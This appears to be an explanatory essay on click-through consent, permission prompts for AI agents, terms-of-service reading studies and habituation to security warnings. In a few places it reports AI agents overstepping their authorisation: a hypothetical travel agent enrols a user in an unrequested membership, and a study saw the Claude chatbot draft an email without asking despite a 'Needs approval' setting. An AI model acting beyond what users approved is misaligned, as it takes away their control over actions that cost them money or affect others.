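# Click-through consent and the moral and legal weight of routine approvals of AI agents' actions

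## What can a click on "I agree" or "Approve" do?

Click-through consent is agreement given by pressing a button on a screen, usually without negotiating and often without reading. It became common with software licences and online shopping, and internet users now give it to terms of service, cookie notices and app permissions. More recently, people have begun clicking to let AI agents act for them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, sending or deleting, as well as answering questions. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse that one action. A user who sees many prompts may start to answer them from habit, with little or no examination. The moral and legal weight of these routine approvals depends partly on what a click can do.

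### Three kinds of click

A person who clicks "I agree" under a set of terms accepts a document that usually covers a whole relationship, including future disputes. Contract law requires assent, meaning outward conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement, whatever the person had in mind. Whether a click counts as assent depends largely on how clearly the screen gives notice of the terms.

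A click on "Accept all" in a cookie notice permits a company to collect or use information about the person who clicks. In the European Union, such consent requires a "statement or clear affirmative action". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the EU's privacy law, does not count a pre-ticked box as such an action. The Board also does not accept consent to data use if the person has only accepted a general privacy policy.

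A click on "Approve" in a permission prompt concerns a single act that is about to happen. In that respect it is the narrowest of the three, but the act often affects others, such as an airline or the recipient of an email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists purchases, messages, deletions and changes to security settings among the actions that may need additional review, because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

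### From proposed action to execution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in its developer documentation how an approval prompt arises. The user sets a task, and the model picks a tool, such as one that runs commands on the user's computer, and fills in the inputs. Before the tool runs, the surrounding software applies, in order, the developer's own checks, rules that forbid actions, rules that require a prompt, the session's general permission mode, and rules that allow actions. The request goes to the user if a rule requires a prompt or if no other step settles it.

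Anthropic explains that execution then pauses until the user answers. The user can approve the action as it stands, change the inputs first, refuse and give a reason, or approve and store a rule so that matching requests skip the prompt next time. Without an answer, the action doesn't run, whereas many websites claim that their terms bind anyone who keeps using the site.

The application's developer decides what the user sees, which is often the command without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it examined. One of its examples is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation. Approving it lets any code in the script run, and the prompt shows none of that code.

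A standing permission is a rule that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking each time. A user who sets one is judging a category of actions, most of which have not come up yet, rather than a single action whose details are on the screen. One click can both approve the current action and set a standing permission. On OpenAI's approval card, "Allow once" covers only the current action, while "Allow low-risk actions" also covers future low-risk actions through the same connected account. "Always allow" is broader still, but OpenAI does not offer it for actions that require additional safety review.

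Some users will see few prompts of either sort. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. If a user prefers manual mode, the prompt to approve a command may still include an option that both approves the command and switches the session to automatic review.

Withdrawing a standing permission can be harder than giving it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Only six of the 21 clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents mostly did better, but when Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way inside the app to permanently revoke access to a folder, because old sessions kept it. They also saw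 the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though the relevant setting read "Needs approval".

### A booking for $480

A hypothetical case can help test the arguments. A user connects an AI travel agent and accepts its terms. The user then approves the agent's first 40 permission prompts, all for harmless steps. Prompt 41 reads "Complete booking, $480" and shows the airline. Only someone who opens a link in the prompt would learn that the fare is non-refundable and that the booking starts a membership that renews. The user clicks "Approve" within a second.

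Prompt 41 contains no false statements. The user did want a trip and has had 40 chances to learn that approving is safe.

### Five effects

The word "consented" covers at least five effects that a user's click might have, so it isn't enough to ask whether the user consented.

| Effect | What changes | In the travel case |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a contract | Two parties now owe each other what they agreed | The user has dealings with the program's maker, the airline and the membership seller |
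| Waiving a claim | A person gives up a moral or legal complaint | The user may or may not still be able to object to losing the refund |
| Giving authority | Another party may now act for the person | The program may have had authority to book, and perhaps to enrol the user |
| Serving as evidence | A record helps to prove what happened | A log shows prompt 41 and the time of the click |
| Moving a loss | A cost shifts from one party to another | Someone has to bear the $480 and the membership fees |

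A click can have some of these five effects without the others, but companies have an interest in getting all five at once. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) come close. The American retailer treats use of its site as agreement to a contract, which includes waivers of jury trials and class actions. Under the terms, a shopper who enables an approved AI shopping agent also authorizes it to sign in, place orders and start returns. Target considers the agent's purchases "transactions authorized by you", and will decide disputes using evidence that includes "relevant evidence of authorization".

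A contract can be valid even if a waiver in it is not. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf and cap the company's liability at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. The terms also acknowledge that some jurisdictions do not allow certain disclaimers and limits, so a user there may be bound by the contract and still have a claim that its wording excludes. The European position on data is similar, since accepting a general policy does not also count as valid consent to data use. A waiver can also be valid without a contract. If a woman tells her neighbour to help himself to apples from her tree, she gives up any complaint about his taking them, and he owes her nothing in return.

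Accepting the travel program's terms creates a relationship with its maker, but if the user then refuses every prompt, the program has no permission to book anything. A click can also set off more than the user authorized. If one click booked the flight and enrolled the user in the membership, but the user authorized only the flight, the enrolment was overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

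Of the effects a click can have, engineers have worked most directly on evidence. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is Google's technical standard for purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for two kinds of approval. In direct approval, the user sees the finished checkout and approves it. In autonomous approval, the user approves constraints beforehand, and the agent later signs for a checkout that must satisfy them. Either way, the parties hold signed records. In a dispute, they can check that nobody has altered the checkout and use the records as evidence of what the user saw.

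That record is good evidence of what was on the screen, but weak evidence of what the user was thinking. A child who picks up an unlocked phone might leave much the same record. In the travel case, a log with exact times would help both sides because it would show that the price was in view and that the user spent less than a second on it. The record also doesn't determine who pays. AP2 describes its purpose as giving payment networks supporting evidence for establishing liability, so the networks still have to decide who is liable.

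Lawmakers can make someone bear a loss without finding that they consented to the transaction, as in banking. *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, the Arizona Legislature's version of a uniform American rule, allows a payment order in a customer's name to take effect as the customer's own "whether or not authorized". This applies only if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. A customer can therefore bear the loss from a thief's transfer. The rule covers payment orders to banks and would not settle an ordinary card purchase like the one in the travel case.

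A person can also validly agree to a payment and still get most or all of the money back. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, subscribers in Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan can cancel within seven days without giving a reason. Even though there is a record that they made a contract and authorized the payment, they get a refund, less a share for any use in the meantime. Who bears the loss is less settled when an agent makes the purchase. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats which laws apply and who is responsible for an agent's mistake as open questions.

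### Two senses of informed consent

A version of this problem arose in medicine long before AI agents, with a signature on a form instead of a click. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued that "informed consent" has two distinct meanings, which the literature had confused.

In the first sense, an informed consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives one when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. Faden and Beauchamp use the word "substantial" because they reject the view that true consent is never possible. A patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor ordered it, much as a child submits to punishment by a school principal, has given no permission and so has not authorized it. Faden and Beauchamp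 call this assent, whereas contract lawyers use "assent" for what makes an agreement binding.

On this account, a person who authorizes an act takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out. She must understand that she is doing this. She can authorize broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one carefully described procedure. This is roughly the difference between a standing permission and a single approval. If the other party acts without negligence, she shares responsibility for the consequences or bears all of it.

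The second sense is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a law or institution whether or not the person understood. Those rules mostly govern the conduct of whoever seeks the consent. They may require certain disclosures, a witness or a day's wait. An institution can check these requirements far more easily than comprehension.

Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who donates a kidney to her injured twin after long reflection and detailed talks with the surgeons. Her authorization is autonomous, but it has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. For the opposite case, they cite a North Carolina statute that treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. The form could count even if the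 patient received no information, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

Permission prompts can produce both mismatches. In one of Anthropic's code examples, the software treats any answer other than "y" as a refusal. A user who studies the request and types "sure" has authorized the action in the first sense, but the software blocks it. If a user presses "y" while looking at another window, the software carries out the action.

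Faden and Beauchamp use the first sense, autonomous authorization, as a benchmark for the second, but they do not conclude that institutions should accept only autonomous authorizations. Other things being equal, one set of consent rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that are not autonomous. They set no minimum percentage, and they allow that cost, efficiency and patients' welfare can justify looser rules, though whoever defends the looser rules bears the burden of proof. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent* (1995), Beauchamp and Faden warn that nobody can pass a test of complete understanding, but that consent "loses all moral significance" if the test is that "the patient signed the form".

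They confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, on historical grounds, but accepted that the underlying idea could cover any substantially autonomous authorization. Hiring an agent was among the everyday examples they considered. Applying the distinction to clicks therefore extends their work, though in a fairly natural way.

In the travel case, if the governing rules treat the click on prompt 41 as valid for everything behind the link, it is effective consent to the flight, the fare conditions and the membership. It is much less clearly an autonomous authorization of all three. The user could see the airline and price at a glance, so there is a decent case that they authorized the flight. They knew nothing of the membership and cannot have authorized it in this sense, unless an earlier, broader permission covered it. The non-refundable fare is a harder case, because many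 travellers half expect that condition without checking.

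## How many people read the terms they accept?

To authorize a contract's terms with substantial understanding, people must learn what the terms are. The obvious way is to read them, and researchers can roughly measure reading because websites and tracking software record which pages people open and for how long.

The largest set of such records concerns software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed people shopping for software online. The 2014 version covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers for retail software opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

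The records date from January 2007 and came from American households that had agreed to install software that logged every web page they visited. The 2009 version, which covers 66 companies, describes how the researchers collected the web address of every licence on the companies' sites and searched the logs for it. Many visitors to a software company's site only want a manual or an update, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who began a secure checkout. For retail software, the share who opened a licence ranged from 0.05% under the loosest definition to 0.17% (six of 3,534) among those who began a checkout.

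Even these figures probably overstate reading, because Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who kept a licence open for one second. The average retail licence was 2,277 words long, which would take an ordinary adult eight to ten minutes to read. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, enough to read perhaps 120 to 145 words. The logs wouldn't show whether someone printed the licence to read later, but few people are likely to have done so.

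### The informed minority

Everyone in the debate over standard terms already accepted that most buyers don't read them. Bakos and colleagues wanted to know whether the few who do could protect the rest. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde had argued in 1979 that they could, an argument economists call the "informed minority" hypothesis. A seller usually can't tell which buyers read the terms, so it has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough readers would refuse to buy on harsh terms, the lost sales would cost the seller more than the harsh terms save, so the seller offers decent terms and the non-readers get them too. Scholars have often used this argument against regulating standard terms, and some American judges have accepted it.

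The number of readers needed to make a seller offer good terms depends on what those terms cost. Suppose a program sells for $100, costs almost nothing to copy, and would cost the seller $20 more per sale if it came with good terms. With 1,000 buyers, the seller makes $80,000 with good terms. If one of the 1,000 reads the licence and refuses to buy on bad terms, the seller still makes $99,900 with bad terms. Good terms earn the seller at least as much only if 200 or more buyers would refuse bad ones. In general, the share of buyers who read the terms has to be at least the extra cost of good terms divided by the profit on a sale with bad ones, assuming that every reader would refuse bad terms.

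Bakos and colleagues arrived at the same 20% threshold from real prices. They used a year of maintenance and support as a stand-in for good terms. Companies charged on average 25 to 30% of the product's price for that service, and Bakos and colleagues assumed that providing it cost somewhat less. The threshold was about 200 times the share of people they had observed reading the terms.

The argument's weak point is its choice of a term that is expensive for the seller. Bakos and colleagues concede that a fairer clause on disputes might cost a seller only 0.1% of the price, so one reader in 1,000 could matter in theory. They doubt that any seller would rewrite a clause to keep one customer in 1,000, which seems right. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences second-hand, from 25 popular review and technology news sites. Across 148,552 visits to software companies, they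 found three shoppers who had looked at anything about licences on those sites.

None of this proves that the licences were unfair, since sellers also care about their reputations. In 2009 a consumer blog noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, the press picked up the story, and Facebook backed down. Very few readers were needed to start that public pressure, but such pressure is unlikely to help customers of a small company that no journalist follows. In an earlier study of 647 software licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, though not all were as harsh as the law allows. When NYU Law Magazine asked her whether the informed minority argument held up, she answered "not in this market" and called for studies of other markets.

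### Putting the terms in front of people

The 2009 sample left out companies that made buyers click "I agree", the ones most relevant to click-through consent. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) added them, for a total of 47,399 households and 81 retailers. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, had just recommended that software sellers use clickwraps, which buyers accept by clicking a button or box that says "I agree". The hope was that people would read clickwraps more than browsewraps, terms that sit behind a link and claim to bind anyone who uses the site.

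Shoppers opened clickwraps only slightly more often than browsewraps, by 0.36 percentage points averaged over six ways of counting. Of 205 buyers who had to click "I agree" beside a link to the licence, three opened it. With numbers this small, the true rate could be between zero and about 3%, but even 3% is far too low to support the informed minority argument.

In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), Marotta-Wurgler used the same households to test whether the number of clicks needed to reach a licence affected how often shoppers opened it. The Spanish version, *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (2017), gives the counts for visits of at least five pages. Shoppers opened the licence in 23 of 8,110 visits when it was one click from the path to purchase, in 13 of 49,079 when it was three clicks away, and in none of 1,160 when it was four. Distance therefore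 matters a little, but shoppers opened the licence in under 0.3% of visits even when it was one click away.

She also found that people who opened a one-sided licence were as likely to buy as people who opened a mild one. If that holds generally, the hypothesis has a further problem, since readers who buy anyway put no pressure on sellers. The evidence here is thinner, though, because shoppers opened a licence only 44 times across all those visits.

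Some programs display the licence during installation, so users don't have to look for it. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports log data on about 2,500 people installing consumer software. Their median time on the licence screen was six seconds.

### Agreeing to give up a first-born child

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% used a "quick join" button to accept it without opening it, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service, which everyone was shown, would have taken about 16 minutes to read, and people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Because these times only measure how long each page stayed open, they don't show how much people took in.

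One trap clause in the terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Another required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company, and it stayed in force until 2050 for users who had no children yet. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. Those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed, so some may have found something they disliked.

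The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the consumer law scholar Jeff Sovern, and students may expect a university exercise to be harmless. But age doesn't seem to explain the result. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch ran a NameDrop experiment in 2022 with 500 people aged 50 and over. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83% agreed to terms that demanded a kidney or an eyeball.

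### The time it would take

Skipping the terms looks less careless given how long it would take to read them. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited once. The median policy on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience data, McDonald and Cranor estimated that people visited 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying these figures by 12 would count many sites repeatedly, so they cut the yearly totals by about a third for work and a quarter for home, which left 1,462 sites.

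McDonald and Cranor estimate that reading policies would take 181 to 304 hours a year. (They list 244 in their table but 201 in their conclusion.) Skimming would still take an estimated 154 hours a year. They based that figure on how long people took to find a company's street address, which was always in the last few lines of the policy.

The correction for repeat visits is the least reliable step. It comes from comparing weekly with monthly counts, but people probably return to the same sites more over a year than over four weeks, so 244 is probably too high. On the other hand, the University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017) points out that the estimate predates "smartphones with dozens of apps".

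More recent documents are long. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the terms of service and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both would take at least an hour for 57 of the services and at least two hours for 34. Those of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, came to 123,049 words, which Obar estimates would take 10.2 hours to read, assuming about 200 words a minute. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed, they would take a little over eight hours.

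### Reasons for skipping

In *Blind Consent?* (2011), Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 American undergraduates why they skipped click-through agreements. Nearly a third of the non-readers mentioned length, and about 30% believed the agreements were all the same. Almost a fifth said they had no choice if they wanted the product, and similar shares said the terms were irrelevant to them or that they didn't care. Hardly anyone complained that they couldn't understand the language, though people without a college education might.

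Plaut and Bartlett found little support for some legal scholars' view that people skip the terms because they have limited mental capacity or dislike effort. Students who enjoyed hard thinking were no more likely to read than the others. The students' answers suggest that they considered reading burdensome and of no benefit. Because people can invent reasons for a habit after the fact, Plaut and Bartlett also ran an experiment to see whether changing these beliefs would change whether people read.

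Researchers built a music website and told students that the study was testing its usability. Each student saw one of six notes before the terms appeared, and the terms came either in full or as a short list of points. The analysis covered 240 of the 257 students who took part. Compared with students who saw a standard note and the full terms, those who were told that the terms differed from other sites' terms spent about 62 seconds longer on them. A note saying that the terms could be changed added 24 seconds, and one saying that they were relevant to the user added 14. A note saying that most people read the terms made no clear difference.

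Spending extra time on the full terms did not teach students much more about them, but shortening the terms did. Students who saw the short version averaged 69% on a quiz about the contents, compared with 57% for those who saw the full version and about 43% expected from guessing. Ten of the thirteen students who refused the terms had seen the short version. The numbers are small, but the split fits the idea that people will occasionally refuse terms if they can take them in quickly.

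An accurate AI summary might help in much the same way. People couldn't ask a chatbot to summarize a licence in 2007, when the software logs were made, or in 2016, when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch first reported on NameDrop. Page timers don't measure this kind of reading, so a person who now pastes the terms into a chatbot and reads a five-sentence summary there would look like a non-reader.

### What people say they read

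People admit to not reading the terms, but they still seem to exaggerate how much they read. About 20% of Plaut and Bartlett's first group said they read at least a little beyond the headings. In another survey, cited by Bakos and colleagues, 60% of students said they skim or read parts of a standard contract before entering a transaction. In the software logs, only one or two people in 1,000 even opened the licence. The surveys and logs measure slightly different things, since a person may read one important contract a year and skip hundreds of licences, but that difference is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

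In *Have you read your privacy policies*, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner cites a figure from Australian consumer advocates that 94% of Australians do not read all the privacy policies that apply to them. The other 6% supposedly do, which would take about 40 minutes a day.

In the music website experiment, students who described themselves as more careful readers did spend longer on the terms, so self-reports have some value. But they may be a poor guide to what people know about the terms. Among iTunes users in the first group, self-described readers and non-readers both answered only about two of six questions about Apple's terms correctly.

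### Knowing the main bargain

A person can skip a contract and still know what they are buying. In the 2009 data, shoppers who reached a checkout had spent a median of seven and a half minutes on the company's site that month, and most of the retailers offered a trial version. Those buyers had probably learned the price and had some idea of what the program did. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that shoppers may care more about price and function than about the licence. In the travel case, someone who never opened the program's terms could still know that it books flights and that this flight costs $480.

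People can be badly wrong about terms they haven't read, even on matters they care about. In Plaut and Bartlett's first group, 61% said that click-through agreements do not let the seller collect and share information about them, although such agreements commonly do. On the music website, five of the nine students who used an option to change the terms for a fee chose to stop the company from sharing their personal information.

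## What happens to attention when prompts keep coming?

People who skip a 2,500-word policy can blame its length, but a cookie notice or permission prompt usually takes only a few seconds to read. These shorter messages keep appearing, though, and most are harmless. People who see many of them start to look less closely.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from 1970, in which the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it and automatically compares what the person sees later with that model. The response weakens when the two match, and partly recovers if the stimulus changes or stops appearing for a while.

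With habituation, a repeated message no longer attracts a person's attention. This differs from tiredness, which would dull the person's response to everything, and from habit, in which a familiar cue automatically triggers an action. Someone who clicks "Approve" without looking may be subject to both habituation and habit.

### Brain scans and a fake app store

Habituation can begin almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later viewings.

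Vance and Jenkins's team, which included several of the same researchers, wanted to know whether attention recovers overnight. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 160 warnings mixed with 100 ordinary software images, and an eye tracker counted how many times their gaze rested on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat between days, but not enough to make up for the decline.

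Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment, because people don't see 160 security warnings a day in ordinary life. Each weekday for three weeks, students visited an online app store, installed three unfamiliar apps on their own Android phones and ranked them. The researchers secretly ran the store but told the students it was independent and might contain dangerous apps. Before each download, students saw a list of the permissions the app required. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started.

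The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, still rejected 76%. In the team's statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by less than 3%, a change that is hard to notice but adds up over about 70 warnings.

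The students still cared about the permissions at the end of the experiment, when they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6 out of 7. They may have learned from experience that installing the apps did no harm, since the researchers had checked that all of them were safe. That could explain part of the decline, but not the gap between the groups, because the students who saw changing warnings had the same harmless experience with the apps.

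### Permissions that people never noticed

Inattention can also have causes other than repetition. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied an early version of Android that listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed another 25 and watched them install apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Of the 25 people in the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed, so fatigue from repeated prompts is very unlikely to explain their inattention.

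Few people understood the permissions either. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed. Even experts found the system hard to follow. After writing a question about the camera permission, the researchers discovered that every app could view and edit the photo library without any permission.

Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. That is only five people, but a far larger share than the one or two software shoppers in 1,000 who opened a licence. Felt and colleagues suggest that the minority who notice and understand permissions could protect other users by writing about them in reviews. This is an easier way for an informed minority to protect others than waiting for sellers to notice lost sales.

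### Warnings that most people heed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested the view of some security experts that users will ignore any warning that stands between them and what they want. Two of those experts wrote that, given a choice between security and dancing pigs, "the user will pick dancing pigs every time". The study used records of 25.4 million browser warnings from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data with the browsers' makers. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past to reach the site.

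| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back from most warnings in five of the six cases, which is strong evidence that people don't always click through. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, often above 50%, but the laboratory setting probably raised them. In one study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

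Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between types of warning. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, but an SSL warning can mean either that someone is intercepting the connection or that the server is badly configured. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research which found that about 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings this way. Frequency seems to explain less. Over about five weeks, Chrome installations with any malware warnings averaged about three each, while those with any SSL warnings averaged nearly four.

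The gap between the browsers' click-through rates on SSL warnings is partly due to differences in which warnings they showed. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Chrome would record nine click-throughs out of ten warnings, and Firefox one out of two, for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked access when certain important sites, such as PayPal, produced an SSL error, so its figures leave out warnings that people might have taken more seriously.

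The Chrome data also contain signs of habituation. The most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked past it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings. Users clicked past those 57% of the time, and half the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, although they note that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work. Unlike the app store experiment, their study couldn't track how one person's attention changed over time.

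*Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but responded less predictably to warnings about sites they knew. Someone who has used a site for years has some reason to doubt a sudden warning about it.

Permission prompts are at a disadvantage to malware warnings in holding people's attention. A browser shows a malware warning because it has found a sign of danger. A phone or an agent shows a permission prompt because an action belongs to a certain category, whether or not anything is wrong, so most prompts will concern harmless actions. The good results for malware warnings therefore suggest that people can pay attention, but they don't show that people will do so for permission prompts.

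### Where the button is

Cookie notices are more like permission prompts in this respect, since they appear during ordinary browsing. Their design has a large effect on what people accept. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the notices on a German shopping site over four months and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left part of the screen. More accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting or preselecting options also changed their choices considerably.

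A field experiment published in 2020 tested eight common consent notice designs on 40 participants. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the page. The sample was small, but *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024) reports preliminary results that support the main finding. The study used a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices people saw in their normal browsing, and hiding the other options behind an extra click was the most effective way to get people to accept.

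Persuasive text may affect people's choices less than how the options are presented. In *Cookie Disclaimers*, Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022) found that the look of the accept and reject options and the label on the reject option significantly affected people's choices, but text favouring one answer did not.

If moving a button changes the answers of a fifth of users, those users weren't determined to express a firm view about tracking. But design doesn't fully explain people's answers, because in the browser extension experiment they accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the notice used no manipulative design. Presumably some didn't mind, and others wanted the notice to go away.

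An extra click had much less effect in the browser warnings. Chrome users got past malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Among Firefox users who made the first two clicks needed to get past an SSL warning, 84% also made the third. An extra click probably matters more for refusing cookies because few people visit a site to do that, while people who have decided to visit a site will put up with another click to get there.

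### When checking pays

Ignoring a prompt can be reasonable, for much the same reason that it can be reasonable not to read a long contract. A user gains from checking a prompt only if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that checking would reveal the harm in time, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

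Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful ones, and each harmful action costs $400. A check is then worth 1/2,000 × 0.5 × $400, or 10 cents. For someone who values their time at $24 an hour, 10 cents is worth 15 seconds, so a proper check that takes longer isn't worth doing. Spending 15 seconds on each of 2,000 such prompts would take more than eight hours and prevent, on average, half of one $400 loss.

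If the possible loss is $4,000 and nothing else changes, a check is worth $1, or two and a half minutes. The right amount of attention therefore varies a lot between prompts, even when the chance of harm is the same.

The value of d depends heavily on what the prompt shows. For the command "python3 setup.py", d is close to zero unless the user opens the script, and opening it also raises c. The same is true of the link in the $480 flight booking. Few people follow such links. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Putting the important fact on the first screen makes checking easier and more useful.

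The formula is of limited use because users rarely know p, and a long run of harmless prompts is weaker evidence about it than they may think. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a person has about a 98% chance of approving 40 in a row without any harm. If one in 100 is harmful, the chance is still about 67%. So after 40 harmless approvals, a user can't easily tell whether an agent is safe enough to ignore or 20 times as dangerous.

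L should include losses to other people. A user who approves a message containing a colleague's private information may lose nothing, and users who count only their own losses will check less than they should. A person who couldn't afford to lose $4,000 also has reason to spend more than $1 to prevent an average loss of $1, as people do when they buy insurance.

### From cheap prompts to a costly one

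Users form a general policy from the prompts they have seen instead of doing this calculation for each new one. A policy that suits most prompts can be wrong for a few.

Suppose a user gets 100 prompts that look alike. A harmful action would cost $40 in 99 of them and $4,000 in the other. With the same p and d as before, checking a $40 prompt is worth 1 cent and checking the $4,000 prompt is worth $1. If each check costs 10 cents, checking all 100 costs $10 and prevents an average loss of only $1.99, so ignoring them all is better. The best policy would be to check only the $4,000 prompt, which would leave the user 90 cents better off than ignoring them all.

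But the user has to find it first. If that takes a two-second glance at every prompt, the glances cost $1.33 in total, which is more than the 90 cents. Ignoring all 100 is then the best choice, unless the costly prompt stands out without a glance. If the possible loss were $40,000, a check would be worth $10, far more than the cost of glancing at every prompt. But someone who reasonably stopped glancing in the first situation may not start again in the second, because they have no sign that the situation has changed.

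Experiments suggest that this happens. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notice about their performance. Half the participants saw a security message, apparently from an outside website, after the first picture, before any notices. The other half saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14 notices.

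One of the messages, a request for permission to learn the user's location, looked much like the performance notice. People who had dismissed the 14 notices had 2.6 times the odds of accepting it, which corresponds to a rise from about 25% to 46%. Acceptance also rose for a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, though the evidence was weaker. It did not rise significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

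These participants had never seen the security message, so they can't have habituated to it directly. Psychologists call it generalization when habituation carries over in this way. To check that people weren't just getting tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People reacted to the duck about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one. Vance, Eargle and colleagues accept that participants may have become more absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The notices also came much faster than they would in normal use.

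*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later study with the same title, partly addresses the second worry with two field experiments and another brain-scanning experiment. Habituation to ordinary notifications again carried over to security warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different response. It also argues that the carry-over can occur even in people who can tell a warning from a notification when asked. If so, teaching users the difference may not help much.

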